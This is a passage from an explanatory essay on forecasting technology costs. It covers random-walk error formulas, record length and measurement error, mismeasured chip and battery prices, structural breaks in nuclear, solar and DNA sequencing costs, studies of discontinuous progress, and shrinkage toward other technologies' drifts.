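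The last column divides the typical error by the average yearly progress. By this measure, the fast technology is the easiest to forecast. Its cost forecast could be off by a factor of six, but the technology usually makes that much progress in less than four years. The slow technology's forecast is typically off by only 17%, but that is nearly eight years of progress. Forecasts for a fast-moving field can therefore be inaccurate about the cost in a given year and still give a useful idea of when the cost will reach a given level.

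## Does a longer or cleaner record of one technology help?

A longer cost record makes forecasts more accurate, mainly those many years ahead, but each extra year helps less than the one before. Removing random errors from the record mainly helps forecasts for the next year or two. Changes in the product itself can do much more damage than random errors. If a record counts a slow old chip and a fast new one as the same unit, it gives the wrong trend, and adding more years won't fix it.

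### What extra years are worth

If costs follow a random walk with independent shocks, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. A longer record shrinks only the τ²/m term, which comes from uncertainty about the drift. For a ten-year forecast, τ + τ²/m approaches 10 as the record grows but never falls below it.

The table shows this for a technology with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.10. The ranges are shares of today's cost and account for the better estimate of volatility that a longer record gives.

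| Yearly changes in the record | τ + τ²/m at ten years | Typical ten-year error (log scale) | 95% range after ten years | 95% range after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.55 | 8% to 168% | 67% to 123% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.45 | 13% to 101% | 71% to 115% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.39 | 16% to 83% | 73% to 112% |
| 40 | 12.5 | 0.35 | 18% to 75% | 74% to 111% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.32 | 20% to 68% | 74% to 110% |

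Extending a record from 5 yearly changes to 40 cuts the typical error of a ten-year forecast by 35%, and about half of that reduction comes from the first five extra years. The same extension cuts the typical error of a one-year forecast by only 8%, because most of that error comes from next year's shock.

Solar modules already have a fairly long record. Farmer and Lafond based their forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, on 33 yearly price changes. If they had known the drift perfectly and nothing else had changed, the top of their 95% range would have dropped from $1.13 to 78 cents a watt, and the bottom would have risen from about 2 cents to 3.

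The length of time a record covers matters more than the number of data points in it. Farmer and Lafond point out that only the first and last points determine the estimated drift. Filling a gap in the middle of a record, or replacing yearly figures with monthly ones, improves the estimate of the volatility but barely changes the central forecast.

Adding a new year of data also improves a forecast more than adding an older one. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 has five yearly changes and wants to predict a technology's cost in 2036. Adding one older year of data would reduce the error variance by 11%. Waiting a year and adding the new figure would reduce it by 25%, because the forecast would then cover only nine years. With 33 yearly changes, the older year would reduce the error variance by less than 1% and the new year by 13%.

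It is therefore hard to make up for an out-of-date record by extending it further back. For a forecast of the cost ten years from now, a record of 20 yearly changes that runs up to today gives the same error variance as an infinitely long record that stopped five years ago, because the second record has to be extrapolated 15 years. Many of the chemical records in the Santa Fe database stopped more than 50 years ago.

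All of this assumes that the technology hasn't changed pace, since its older years could then make the forecast worse.

### The test with longer windows

Farmer and Lafond ran most of their hindcasts with only five yearly changes because a short window leaves more years to forecast, though they didn't think it was the best choice for real forecasts. When they repeated the hindcasts with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes, the errors fell as the window grew, roughly as they should if each technology's drift and volatility are constant. They thought a window longer than 16 might do better still. They also tried windows of up to 35 changes, with similar results.

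This is good evidence that older years contain useful information. If drifts had changed often and by a lot, the long windows should have produced less accurate forecasts than the short ones. But the test overstates the gain in accuracy.

Farmer and Lafond normalised each forecast error by the volatility estimated from the same window. A longer window reduces this normalised error by improving both the forecast and the volatility estimate. The table shows the two effects separately for ten-year forecasts, using the formula for independent shocks.

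| Yearly changes in the window | Raw squared error, in units of K² | Multiplier for estimating the volatility | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 3 | 105 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 1.4 | 31.5 |
| 12 | 18.3 | 1.22 | 22.4 |
| 16 | 16.25 | 1.15 | 18.75 |

When the record grows from 4 to 16 changes, the normalised squared error should fall by a factor of 5.6, but the raw squared error should fall by a factor of only 2.2, which typically puts forecasts about 32% closer to the actual cost. The rest of the fall in the normalised error comes from a better estimate of volatility. Farmer and Lafond started at four changes because the average normalised squared error would be infinite with three.

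Few technologies have records long enough for the larger windows. A ten-year forecast from a window of 16 yearly changes needs 27 years of data. Judging by the lengths of the records, only six of the 53 technologies have that much: milk, transistors, memory chips, solar modules, primary aluminium and primary magnesium. They allow 112 such forecasts, 53 of them for milk. A window of four changes allows 308 ten-year forecasts across 30 technologies. With a window of 35, only milk allows forecasts more than four years ahead.

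The comparison of windows is therefore partly a comparison of different technologies. Products with long records may also have unusually steady drifts, as milk seems to, and long windows would suit them best. A fairer test, which Farmer and Lafond don't report, would use every window on the same technologies and forecast dates, and would give errors in cost as well as normalised errors.

Lafond and colleagues also tried several windows in their tests of Wright's law, and the forecast errors remained compatible with simulations in which nothing about a technology changed. This supports the same conclusion, but from nearly the same records. For a technology with 10 or 20 years of data and no sign of a change in trend, a forecaster should probably use all of it.

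### Random errors in the numbers

Suppose that each recorded cost differs from the true cost by a random error with a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, and that errors in different years are independent. An error in the latest figure gives the forecast the wrong starting point and also tilts the estimated trend, so it moves the forecast by 1 + τ/m times its size. An error in the oldest figure only tilts the trend, so it moves the forecast by τ/m times its size in the opposite direction. Errors in the figures between them don't affect the central forecast.

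The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

added variance = s²[(1 + τ/m)² + (τ/m)²]

For a technology with a volatility of 0.10 whose recorded costs are typically off by about 5% (s = 0.05), measurement error adds 0.0025 × 5 = 0.0125 to the variance of a ten-year forecast made from ten yearly changes. Future shocks and the uncertain drift add 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. Perfect measurement would therefore remove only about 6% of the total variance and reduce the typical forecast error by about 3%.

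The next table gives the share of the error variance that perfect measurement would remove for other records and horizons.

| Yearly changes in the record | One-year forecast | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 22% | 6% |
| 20 | 21% | 4% |
| 40 | 20% | 3% |

Clean data matter most for short forecasts because their errors are small and a wrong starting point accounts for much of them. After ten years, real shocks have usually changed the cost by much more than the measurement error. Even the 24% in the top row corresponds to a typical error only 13% smaller.

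If forecasters can check only a few numbers, they should check the first and last ones in the record. This matters less if they estimate the drift by fitting a line through every point, as Nagy and colleagues did in their tests, because the line is less sensitive to an error in any one year.

Random errors affect the forecast range more than the central forecast. They make costs look more volatile than they are, because an error in one year's figure distorts the changes both to and from that year. In the example, the measured volatility would be about 0.12 instead of 0.10. With clean data, the ten-year range would be nearly a fifth narrower on the logarithmic scale, but the central forecast would hardly improve.

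Measurement errors also make past forecasts look worse than they were. In a hindcast, the "actual" cost contains a measurement error too, so even a perfect forecast would appear wrong. For one-year forecasts from five changes, measurement error would then account for 34% of the apparent error variance.

The size of these errors is hard to estimate in real records, and Nagy and colleagues say that nobody can measure them directly in their database. The correlation between neighbouring yearly changes gives indirect evidence. If the 2005 figure is too high by chance, the change from 2004 to 2005 will look too high and the change from 2005 to 2006 too low. Random errors should therefore make neighbouring changes tend to go in opposite directions, with a correlation of about −0.17 in the example.

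Farmer and Lafond mostly found positive correlations instead, so random measurement error is unlikely to be the main reason recorded costs fluctuate. Such error could still be present, partly hidden by the positive correlation that yearly averaging creates.

### When the product changes

Unrecorded changes in quality, by contrast, don't average out. If a product gets 5% better each year and its record ignores this, the record will understate ten years of progress by a factor of about 1.6. A 40-year record with the same omission would give a more precise estimate of the trend, but the estimate would still be too low.

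Quality changes can also make a product more expensive. Farmer and Lafond note that cleaner and safer power stations cost more, which has raised the price of electricity from coal and nuclear plants. These improvements benefit society but don't change the electricity the buyer gets.

If unrecorded quality improves by a steady 5% a year, a forecast of the recorded price can still be accurate, even though it understates progress. That forecast fails when the quality improvement speeds up or slows down, because this looks like a change in the cost trend.

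### The slowdown in chip prices

Something similar happened to the official American price index for microprocessors, although the cause was a change in pricing. The Producer Price Index follows the price of each chip model over time. Intel, the dominant manufacturer, cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, so the index fell quickly. After 2009, it did so for only about 20% of new chips. Intel kept introducing better chips at attractive prices, but the index missed most of that progress because it followed the prices of existing models.

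In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) instead estimated hedonic indexes, which use a regression to separate the effect of quality on price from the effect of time. For their preferred version, they measured quality with benchmark tests of how well a chip performs standard tasks. They used only prices from early in a chip's life, because the list prices of older chips may no longer have matched what buyers paid.

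They also tried measuring quality by technical characteristics such as clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs each second. But clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because the chips were getting too hot. Intel then improved performance in other ways, such as putting several processing cores on one chip, and indexes based on technical characteristics missed much of the improvement.

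The table shows the average yearly fall in each index. The last column gives the result of a simple hindcast that extends the 2000–2004 rate for another nine years. A value of 1 would mean a perfect forecast.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 | Actual 2013 price divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark performance, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% | 0.7 |
| Benchmark performance, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% | 1.8 |
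| Technical characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% | About 23 |
| Technical characteristics, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% | About 16 |
| Producer Price Index | 48% | 26% | 6% | About 60 |

The forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.4 with the preferred index and about 60 with the official one. All five indexes had fallen at similar rates up to 2004, so the forecaster would have predicted a steep decline with any of them. Nearly all the difference in the errors comes from how the indexes measured prices after that. Hindcasts on a database that contains records like this can make a good forecast look badly wrong.

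By 2013 the choice of index would also have changed the forecast. Extending the latest official trend for ten years would have predicted a fall of 46%, while the preferred index implied a fall of more than 99%.

The preferred index is open to dispute. On average, the benchmark performance of new chips rose by 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, while their list prices fell by about 11% a year. The price of a unit of performance therefore fell by roughly 37% a year in the first period and 31% a year in the second. The preferred index fell faster because buyers paid a premium for speed. In most years, a chip with 1% better performance cost 2% to 3% more. But even the simpler calculation shows only a mild slowdown, whereas in the official figures prices almost stopped falling.

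In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) also found no sharp slowdown in the 2000s. They took account of new types of chips and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation fell rapidly until the mid-2010s and more slowly since then. Anyone who relied on the official chip index would have dated the slowdown about a decade too early.

### Computers and computations

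A forecaster may also have to choose among several reasonable units. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared official computer prices with the cost of performing a standard set of computations. After inflation, the US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell by about 18% a year from 1990 to 2004. The cost of computation fell by about 58% a year from 1990 to 2002. These are logarithmic rates, so after ten years the price index would be at 17% of its starting level and the cost of computation at 0.3%.

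Some of this gap arises because people who buy computers pay for more than computing power. Nordhaus found that in late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a processor that cost $218. The other $591 paid for things like the hard drive, disc reader, software and assembly. A school planning to buy computers needs a forecast of the price of a whole machine, while a weather service may care more about the cost of a calculation.

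Direct tests of performance don't always agree either. When Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 machines over 11 months, performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one and 38% on the other. Both estimates were imprecise because the period was so short, but the tests' publishers couldn't explain the discrepancy. In another comparison, of seven machines, two benchmarks gave rates of 66% and 67%.

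It is possible to build a consistent record over a very long period. Nordhaus joined different measures of performance, from the speed of adding machines to modern benchmarks, and checked the result with a simple experiment. A personal computer did a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications about 470 billion times as fast as a person calculating by hand. The joined index gave a similar figure, about 410 billion, although the check covered only arithmetic and not the many other things computers could do by then.

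### Twenty-five records of the same battery

Estimates of how quickly lithium-ion batteries became cheaper can vary widely with the choice of record, even when the records use the same unit. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) collected 25 series of the cost or price of battery cells per kilowatt-hour of storage. The annual decline ranged from 4.8% to 23% across the series. If those rates continued for ten years, the slowest would leave the price at 61% of its starting level and the fastest at 7%.

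In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) extended the trends from series that other researchers had used. Cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour in 2009 according to one series and in 2027 according to another. The projected dates for reaching $20 ranged from 2015 to 2042.

Some of these differences are real. Cylindrical cells tend to be cheaper for a given capacity than flat ones, so a series that covers only cylindrical cells differs from one that averages all shapes. Other differences come from how people collected the data. Researchers who bought a few cells for a laboratory paid far higher prices than a large manufacturer would. Some series were also close copies of others, so the 25 series provide fewer than 25 independent measurements.

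Ziegler and Trancik traced the figures back to their original sources where they could, adjusted them for inflation and separated the types of cell. In their combined series for all cells, the price fell by 13% a year from 1992 to 2016. Batteries also became smaller for the same capacity, and when Ziegler and Trancik counted this improvement too, the rate rose to 17%. After ten years, a 13% annual fall leaves 25% of the starting price, compared with 16% at the faster rate. The faster rate makes more sense for phones and cars, where space is limited, than for batteries beside a solar farm.

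The projections were meant to show the effect of uncertain data, not to test which series forecasts best. Their wide range of dates shows that the choice of record can change a forecast by decades, but it doesn't show how much more accurate the combined series would have been.

### Prices instead of costs

Companies rarely publish their costs, so many records give the price buyers paid instead. Lafond and colleagues note that this creates a bias whenever prices and costs change at different rates, as they often do when companies set prices with future savings in mind.

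Suppose a company's costs fall by 5% a year. It starts by charging twice what the product costs to make, but competitors arrive, and after ten years it charges only 10% more than cost. Its price has therefore fallen by about 10.5% a year. Extending that trend for another ten years gives a price that is 33% of the current one. But the profit margin is almost gone and can't keep shrinking. If it stays where it is and costs keep falling at 5% a year, the price will be 60% of the current one, nearly twice the forecast. A forecaster could have avoided this mistake with a record of costs, but not with a longer run of prices from the same decade of shrinking margins.

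### Would consistent units improve the hindcasts?

Farmer and Lafond expected cleaner data to improve forecasts, but they lacked the resources to correct their records and test this. Dropping every questionable record would have left them with little data. The evidence from chips and batteries supports their view that inconsistent units can badly distort a trend, but we can't tell from it how much cleaning a whole database would reduce the average forecast error.

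Researchers could test whether a cleaner record helps by running the same hindcasts twice, once with the original records and once with corrected ones, and comparing both sets of forecasts with the corrected outcomes. They would need to make the corrections without checking which ones produced the smoothest trends, since a smooth trend is easy to forecast.

The benefit of consistent units would probably vary a lot between products, since a tonne of benzene is much the same product as it was in 1960. Most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's tests are chemicals, so the average forecast there might improve only slightly, even if forecasts for electronics improved a lot.

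## What happens when a trend changes?

When a technology's pace of improvement changes by a fairly large amount, old data can make a forecast worse because they describe a trend that has ended. After a modest change, a forecaster usually does better by keeping some or even all of the old data. Noticing the change is the harder problem, since a new trend can take years or even decades to stand out from the ordinary ups and downs in costs.

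### Jumps, new drifts and new volatility

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series. In the random walk model, the level of cost, the drift or the volatility can change, and each change harms forecasts in a different way.

Suppose a new safety rule raises a product's price by 35% in one year (0.3 on the logarithmic scale) and then has no further effect. If the jump comes after the forecast is made, every later price will be 35% higher than it would have been. If it comes during the estimation window, the forecaster will mistake part of it for a trend. With ten yearly changes in the window, the jump adds 0.03 to the estimated drift, which makes a ten-year forecast 35% too high. With only five, a ten-year forecast would be 82% too high. The jump also inflates the estimated volatility, so the forecast range stays too wide until the jump drops out of the window.

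A break in drift causes a forecast error that starts small and compounds over time. If a technology's drift changes from −0.10 to −0.05 just after a forecast, the actual cost will be 5% above the forecast after one year, 65% above it after ten years, and 2.7 times the forecast after twenty.

A change in volatility makes a forecast's probabilities wrong, even though the central forecast stays the same. If volatility doubles just after someone makes a ten-year forecast from ten yearly changes, the 95% range will contain the outcome only about 81% of the time.

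When a price rises 15% in a single year, a forecaster can't yet tell whether the rise is an ordinary shock, a one-off jump, the first year of a new drift or a sign of higher volatility.

### How far back to look

Suppose the drift changed by δ exactly k years ago, and the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes, where m is greater than k. Of those changes, k reflect the new drift and m − k reflect the old one. The estimated drift is therefore wrong by δ(m − k)/m on average, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies that mistake by τ. Squaring it and adding the usual error from shocks and estimation gives

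expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m) + τ²δ²((m − k)/m)²

A longer window reduces the first part and increases the second. The table gives the squared error for a ten-year forecast when volatility is 0.10 and any change in drift happened five years ago. The last row averages the forecasts from all 16 windows between 5 and 20 years.

| Yearly changes used | No change in drift | Drift changed by 0.05 | Drift changed by 0.10 |
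|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Average of 5 to 20 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Five years after the smaller change, the best single window is eight or nine years, which includes three or four years of the old trend. But the choice of window matters little, and even 20 years of data is slightly better than only the five years since the change. After the larger change, using 20 years instead of five raises the squared error from 0.30 to 0.71, so a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

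Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best window:

m = k / (1 − K²/(2kδ²))

The formula doesn't depend on the forecast horizon, so the same window is best for a two-year forecast and a twenty-year one. If K² is at least 2kδ², the formula has no sensible solution and the forecaster should use every available year. With a volatility of 0.10 and a change five years ago, this is the case for any change in drift smaller than about 0.03.

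Econometricians have studied this trade-off in more general settings. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that data from before a break can improve a forecast even when the forecaster knows the break happened. Old data are more useful when the break is small and recent. They are also more useful when the series was less volatile before the break, because less volatile data give a more precise estimate.

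In practice, forecasters know neither the date of the break nor its size. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, note that just after a break, when its size matters most, there are too few new observations to estimate it, and that by the time there are enough, the forecaster can often manage without the old data.

Their remedy is to average the forecasts from many windows, as in the last row of the table, which gives recent years extra weight without requiring a guess about the break. In their calculations for a series of 100 observations, averaging raised the squared error of a one-step forecast by about 1% of the noise variance when there was no break. With a break of one standard deviation of the noise, averaging typically reduced the squared error by about a third of that variance compared with using all the data. Technology records are much shorter,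 but the table suggests that averaging likewise adds a little error if the trend has held and removes a good deal more if it has changed.

Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, develop a test for whether a forecaster should discard all the data from before a break in the trend. In the example above, if the break date is known, their test implies that using only the latest five of the 20 years of data improves the forecast when the drift has changed by more than about 0.05. If the forecaster has to estimate the date, the change may need to be up to three times as large. In a large set of American economic and financial series, a standard test found two to three times as many breaks as their test, which counts only breaks that matter for forecasting. Allowing only for those breaks also made the forecasts more accurate, so a forecaster who reacts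 to every statistically detectable change will react too often.

### How soon a cost record reveals a change

Suppose a forecaster knows the old drift exactly and compares it with the average change since the suspected break. After k years, that average has a standard error of K/√k. The difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, when

k = 4K²/δ²

This is optimistic, because real forecasters have to estimate the old drift and guess when it changed. The table applies it to technologies whose costs departed from what forecasters might have expected. For microprocessors, it uses the volatility of 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors.

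| Technology | Change | Volatility | δ | Years to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear electricity | Rising instead of flat | 0.22 | 0.13 | 12 |
| Solar modules, 2000s | Flat instead of falling 10% a year | 0.15 | 0.10 | 9 |
| DNA sequencing, 2008 | Sudden collapse in cost | 0.20 | 2.6 | Less than 1 |
| Microprocessors, official index | Yearly fall slows from 48% to 26% | 0.24 | 0.35 | 2 |
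| Microprocessors, price per unit of performance | Yearly fall slows from 37% to 31% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 28 |

### Nuclear power

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and many people expected nuclear electricity to become cheaper with experience. According to Phenomenal World (2023), construction costs instead rose alongside cumulative capacity from the 1970s to the early 1990s in the United States, Japan and West Germany. The usual explanations for the American increases include stricter safety rules and longer construction, which left owners paying interest for years before they could sell any electricity. In more recent programmes in India and South Korea, costs have stayed flat or fallen by 1 to 2% a year.

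The American record is so erratic that even the size of the trend is unclear. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of +0.13 over 20 years of data, which implies that costs rose about twelvefold, yet they describe the general increase as a factor of two or three. An unusually low first figure and a high last one could explain the gap. The rise would have become statistically clear after about 12 years if the drift was 0.13, but only after more than 50 if costs just tripled over those 20 years.

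The data also arrived late. Farmer and Lafond's figures list each plant's cost under the year it started operating, and *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that a nuclear plant can take ten years from the first feasibility study to startup. A figure for 1980 may therefore reflect a design from 1970. Budget overruns at half-built plants would have given a much earlier warning than the costs of finished ones.

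American forecasts of nuclear costs stayed too low for several decades. Forecasters can be excused for the first decade because cost data arrived slowly, but after that they had plenty of finished plants to learn from. They could have stopped predicting that the next plant would be cheap even without statistical proof that costs were rising.

Experience with coal plants may have encouraged the optimism. By 1970, the construction costs of American coal plants had been falling for most of the century, and Farmer and Lafond report that this trend reversed only around 1980.

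### The solar plateau

Solar module prices stopped falling for several years before 2008, and in some years they rose. Generous subsidies, especially in Germany and Spain, had increased demand faster than polysilicon makers could expand. New polysilicon factories then opened, Chinese manufacturers grew rapidly, and by 2013 modules cost roughly three quarters less than in 2008.

Forecasts based on only the latest five years of data would have been misleading in both 2008 and 2013. In 2008, prices had barely fallen over the previous five years, and a forecast that they would stay flat would have been about four times too high by 2013. A forecast based on the long-run fall of 10% a year would still have been about 2.4 times too high. In the five years to 2013, prices fell by about a quarter each year. Extending that trend to 2030 gives a price of less than one cent a watt, compared with 15 cents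 from Farmer and Lafond's 33-year trend.

The price record alone could not have settled whether the plateau was temporary. At solar's volatility, a halt in progress would take about nine years to become statistically clear, and the plateau ended sooner. Data on polysilicon were more informative because they showed that one material was scarce and that companies were building factories to make more of it, which is a good reason to expect a shock to fade. Such data would have helped predict the direction of prices, but probably not how far they would fall.

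### DNA sequencing in 2008

Farmer and Lafond's data on sequencing costs come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks what its sequencing centres spend. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, and then to about $340,000 a year later.

The yearly changes up to 2007 were fairly regular. A forecaster using the latest five changes would have predicted $4.7 million for October 2008, with a 95% range of about $2.5 million to $8.6 million. That forecast would have been almost 14 times too high, and the cost record contained no sign of the coming error.

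The cause was a new type of machine that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. Companies had been selling them since about 2005, so someone following the industry could have known about them before the centres switched over. Forecasters needed information about these products rather than about past costs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any mathematical description of a technology's costs is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially, and DNA sequencing is a clear example.

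After the collapse, forecasters could see that the cost was falling faster, but not how long the new pace would last. The cost kept falling quickly until 2011, when it was about $7,700. A forecaster using the five changes up to that year would have extended a decline caused by a one-off switch to better machines, and predicted about $430 for 2013. The actual cost was about $5,100, so the forecast would have been 12 times too low.

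### Slower chips, or slower indexes

A forecaster would have noticed the apparent break in the official index of microprocessor prices within a couple of years. But Byrne and colleagues traced much of the break to how the index measured prices, so a forecaster who reacted quickly would have abandoned a trend that was still largely intact.

If the price per unit of performance was as volatile as transistor costs, its milder slowdown would have taken nearly three decades to confirm. The halt in clock speeds was visible much sooner, but it was ambiguous because chips kept improving in other ways.

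Some changes are too gradual to have a specific date. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which the percentage rate of improvement in computers increased over very long periods. They suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of about 50 years or less.

### Learning rates that change with age

Whether a trend has broken can depend on which law the forecaster uses. Our World in Data describes how the prices of American military equipment fell faster during the Second World War, as production grew, and more slowly after it. Under Moore's law, the drift changed twice. Wright's law can fit both changes without a break, if the forecaster knows how production will grow.

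But the percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, can also change. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues looked for breakpoints in both the learning rate and the yearly rate of cost reduction. They divided each technology's growth into formative, accelerating-growth and steady-growth phases. The table shows how often each rate increased from one phase to the next.

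| Transition | Learning rate increased | Yearly cost reduction increased |
|---|---|---|
| Formative to accelerating growth | 35 of 49 records | 25 of 51 records |
| Accelerating to steady growth | 10 of 17 records | 6 of 19 records |

Simple arithmetic explains the paradox in the title. If costs fall 15% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, costs fall by 7.8% a year. If the learning rate later improves to 20% but production takes five years to double, costs fall by only 4.4% a year.

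The evidence for the first transition is fairly strong, though several records cover the same technology in different countries, so they aren't independent. The numbers for the second are small enough that chance could explain them. The slowdown in yearly cost reduction comes entirely from national records, because costs fell faster in both of the worldwide records that reached steady growth. Wang and colleagues located the breakpoints using complete histories, with at least three or five data points on each side, so a forecaster would have to wait for the later points before locating the same breakpoint.

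Some changes in pace can be predicted from a breakdown of costs, as with wind farms. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes the same effect in a model of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

The same limit applies to coal-fired electricity. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of its total cost and the plant at another 40%, and the price of coal has no long-term trend. If the plant became 5% cheaper each year and nothing else changed, the total cost would fall by 2% in the first year but by less than 1% a year two decades later.

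Costs also depend on the size of each unit. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) explained the costs of power technologies better by counting the savings from building larger units separately from those due to experience. They warn that a single learning rate may underestimate how far the costs of new technologies will fall. However, a forecaster who separates the two effects must also predict how large the units will become.

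Policy could also change learning rates. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examines how changes in the learning rates of eight energy technologies correlate with government programmes to deploy them. All eight had such programmes, so without a comparison group, the study can't show how often learning rates change when there is no programme.

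### Jumps worth a century of progress

The research group AI Impacts looked for much more extreme breaks because it wanted to know whether artificial intelligence might advance in a sudden leap. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the group gathered suspected leaps from its own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. It then collected data on related measures, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the height of the tallest building.

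The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 five years later would represent 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The group called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least 100. It called a discontinuity robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

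| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

One invention can cause leaps in several related measures, so the group also counted events. Sixty-three events produced all 88 discontinuities, and ten of them produced the large, robust ones. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message. The group found no discontinuities of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs or the energy of particle accelerators.

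The results depend on which curve the group extended. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of large warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate keeps rising. The same number of years also represents very different amounts of progress on different trends. A century of progress would cut costs by a factor of about seven at a drift of −0.02, but by a factor with more than 20 digits at −0.50.

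By this standard, the collapse in sequencing costs wasn't a discontinuity. Costs had already been falling so fast that the drop to October 2008 amounted to only about seven years of progress in one year, which put it six years ahead of the trend. A break can therefore ruin a cost forecast and still fall well short of the study's threshold.

The study also doesn't show how often ordinary technologies make such leaps, because the group chose trends that it suspected of having one. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust discontinuity, and the group describes its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which tried to estimate a base rate, found 12 apparent big discontinuities among 50 technologies. It assumed that a third would prove large and robust after closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and suggested that even this might be too high.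 The one-third is a guess, so the 8% is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

AI Impacts also calculated an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, which would mean about a 2% chance of one in a 20-year forecast. The choice of trends pushes this figure up, but records that cover thousands of years with few data points push it down, so it isn't a reliable upper bound.

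### Are breaks already in the error bars?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear structural breaks in their records. They didn't model these breaks, but they argue that this hardly matters for their conclusions, because every break in the test period worsened some forecasts and so added to the errors they measured. They think breaks are "not so large and so common" as to prevent useful forecasts.

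The way the errors grow with the horizon supports them. Suppose every technology's drift changed by half its volatility at the moment of each forecast. For forecasts based on five yearly changes, the squared error would then exceed the formula for independent shocks by about 21% at one year, 62% at five years and 100% at twenty. The real errors were already about twice as large as the formula implies at short horizons, and the gap didn't widen in this way. Frequent, lasting changes in drift are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the extra error. The hindcasts with longer windows also support this conclusion.

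The removal of 13 non-improving technologies weakens this argument, but less than it might seem. A technology with a 20-year record, a volatility of 0.10 and a drift of −0.10 in the first half would still pass the filter if progress stopped completely in the second half. It would fail only if costs rose by more than about 4% a year in that second half. The filter therefore kept many technologies that stalled and removed those with strong reversals, the breaks that harm forecasts most.

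Short records are a bigger limitation. A technology with 15 years of data allows forecasts only nine years ahead after the five-change window, and a break near the end of the record barely affects the results. Most of the chemical records also stop before the oil shock of 1973. The breaks in the hindcasts therefore come from a few decades of mostly steady industrial growth, and errors could be larger in a more turbulent period.

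Averaging also hides how large the error in a single forecast can be when a trend breaks. The short sequencing record supplies only 28 of the 6,391 forecasts. Its one-year forecast from October 2007 missed by about 13 times the volatility estimated from the previous five changes. Across all 684 one-year forecasts that the records allow, that miss raises the average squared error by only about a tenth of the value the formula predicts. The pooled error bars may be about right for a large collection of technologies but far too narrow for the few whose trends are about to change.

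## Do records of many other technologies help?

Records of other technologies help most when a technology is young and has a short record of its own. They can show how large forecast errors usually are and which values of an unknown constant are plausible, but they can't predict future shocks to a particular technology. They also mislead if that technology is unlike the others.

Farmer and Lafond pooled the cost forecast errors of 53 technologies to learn their typical size and distribution, which no single record was long enough to show. Forecasters can also use pooled records to estimate a constant that is hard to infer from one short record, such as how strongly one year's shock carries over into the next. Or they can use pooled records to set a prior, the range of values they consider plausible before looking at a particular technology's data.

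### Borrowing a drift from other technologies

Suppose a technology has five yearly cost changes, a volatility of 0.10 and an estimated drift of −0.15. Similar technologies have an average drift of −0.06, and their true drifts vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.04. The five changes may have been unusually good years, so a sensible estimate lies somewhere between −0.15 and −0.06. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If both sources of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the best weight for the technology's own estimate is

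weight = s² / (s² + K²/m)

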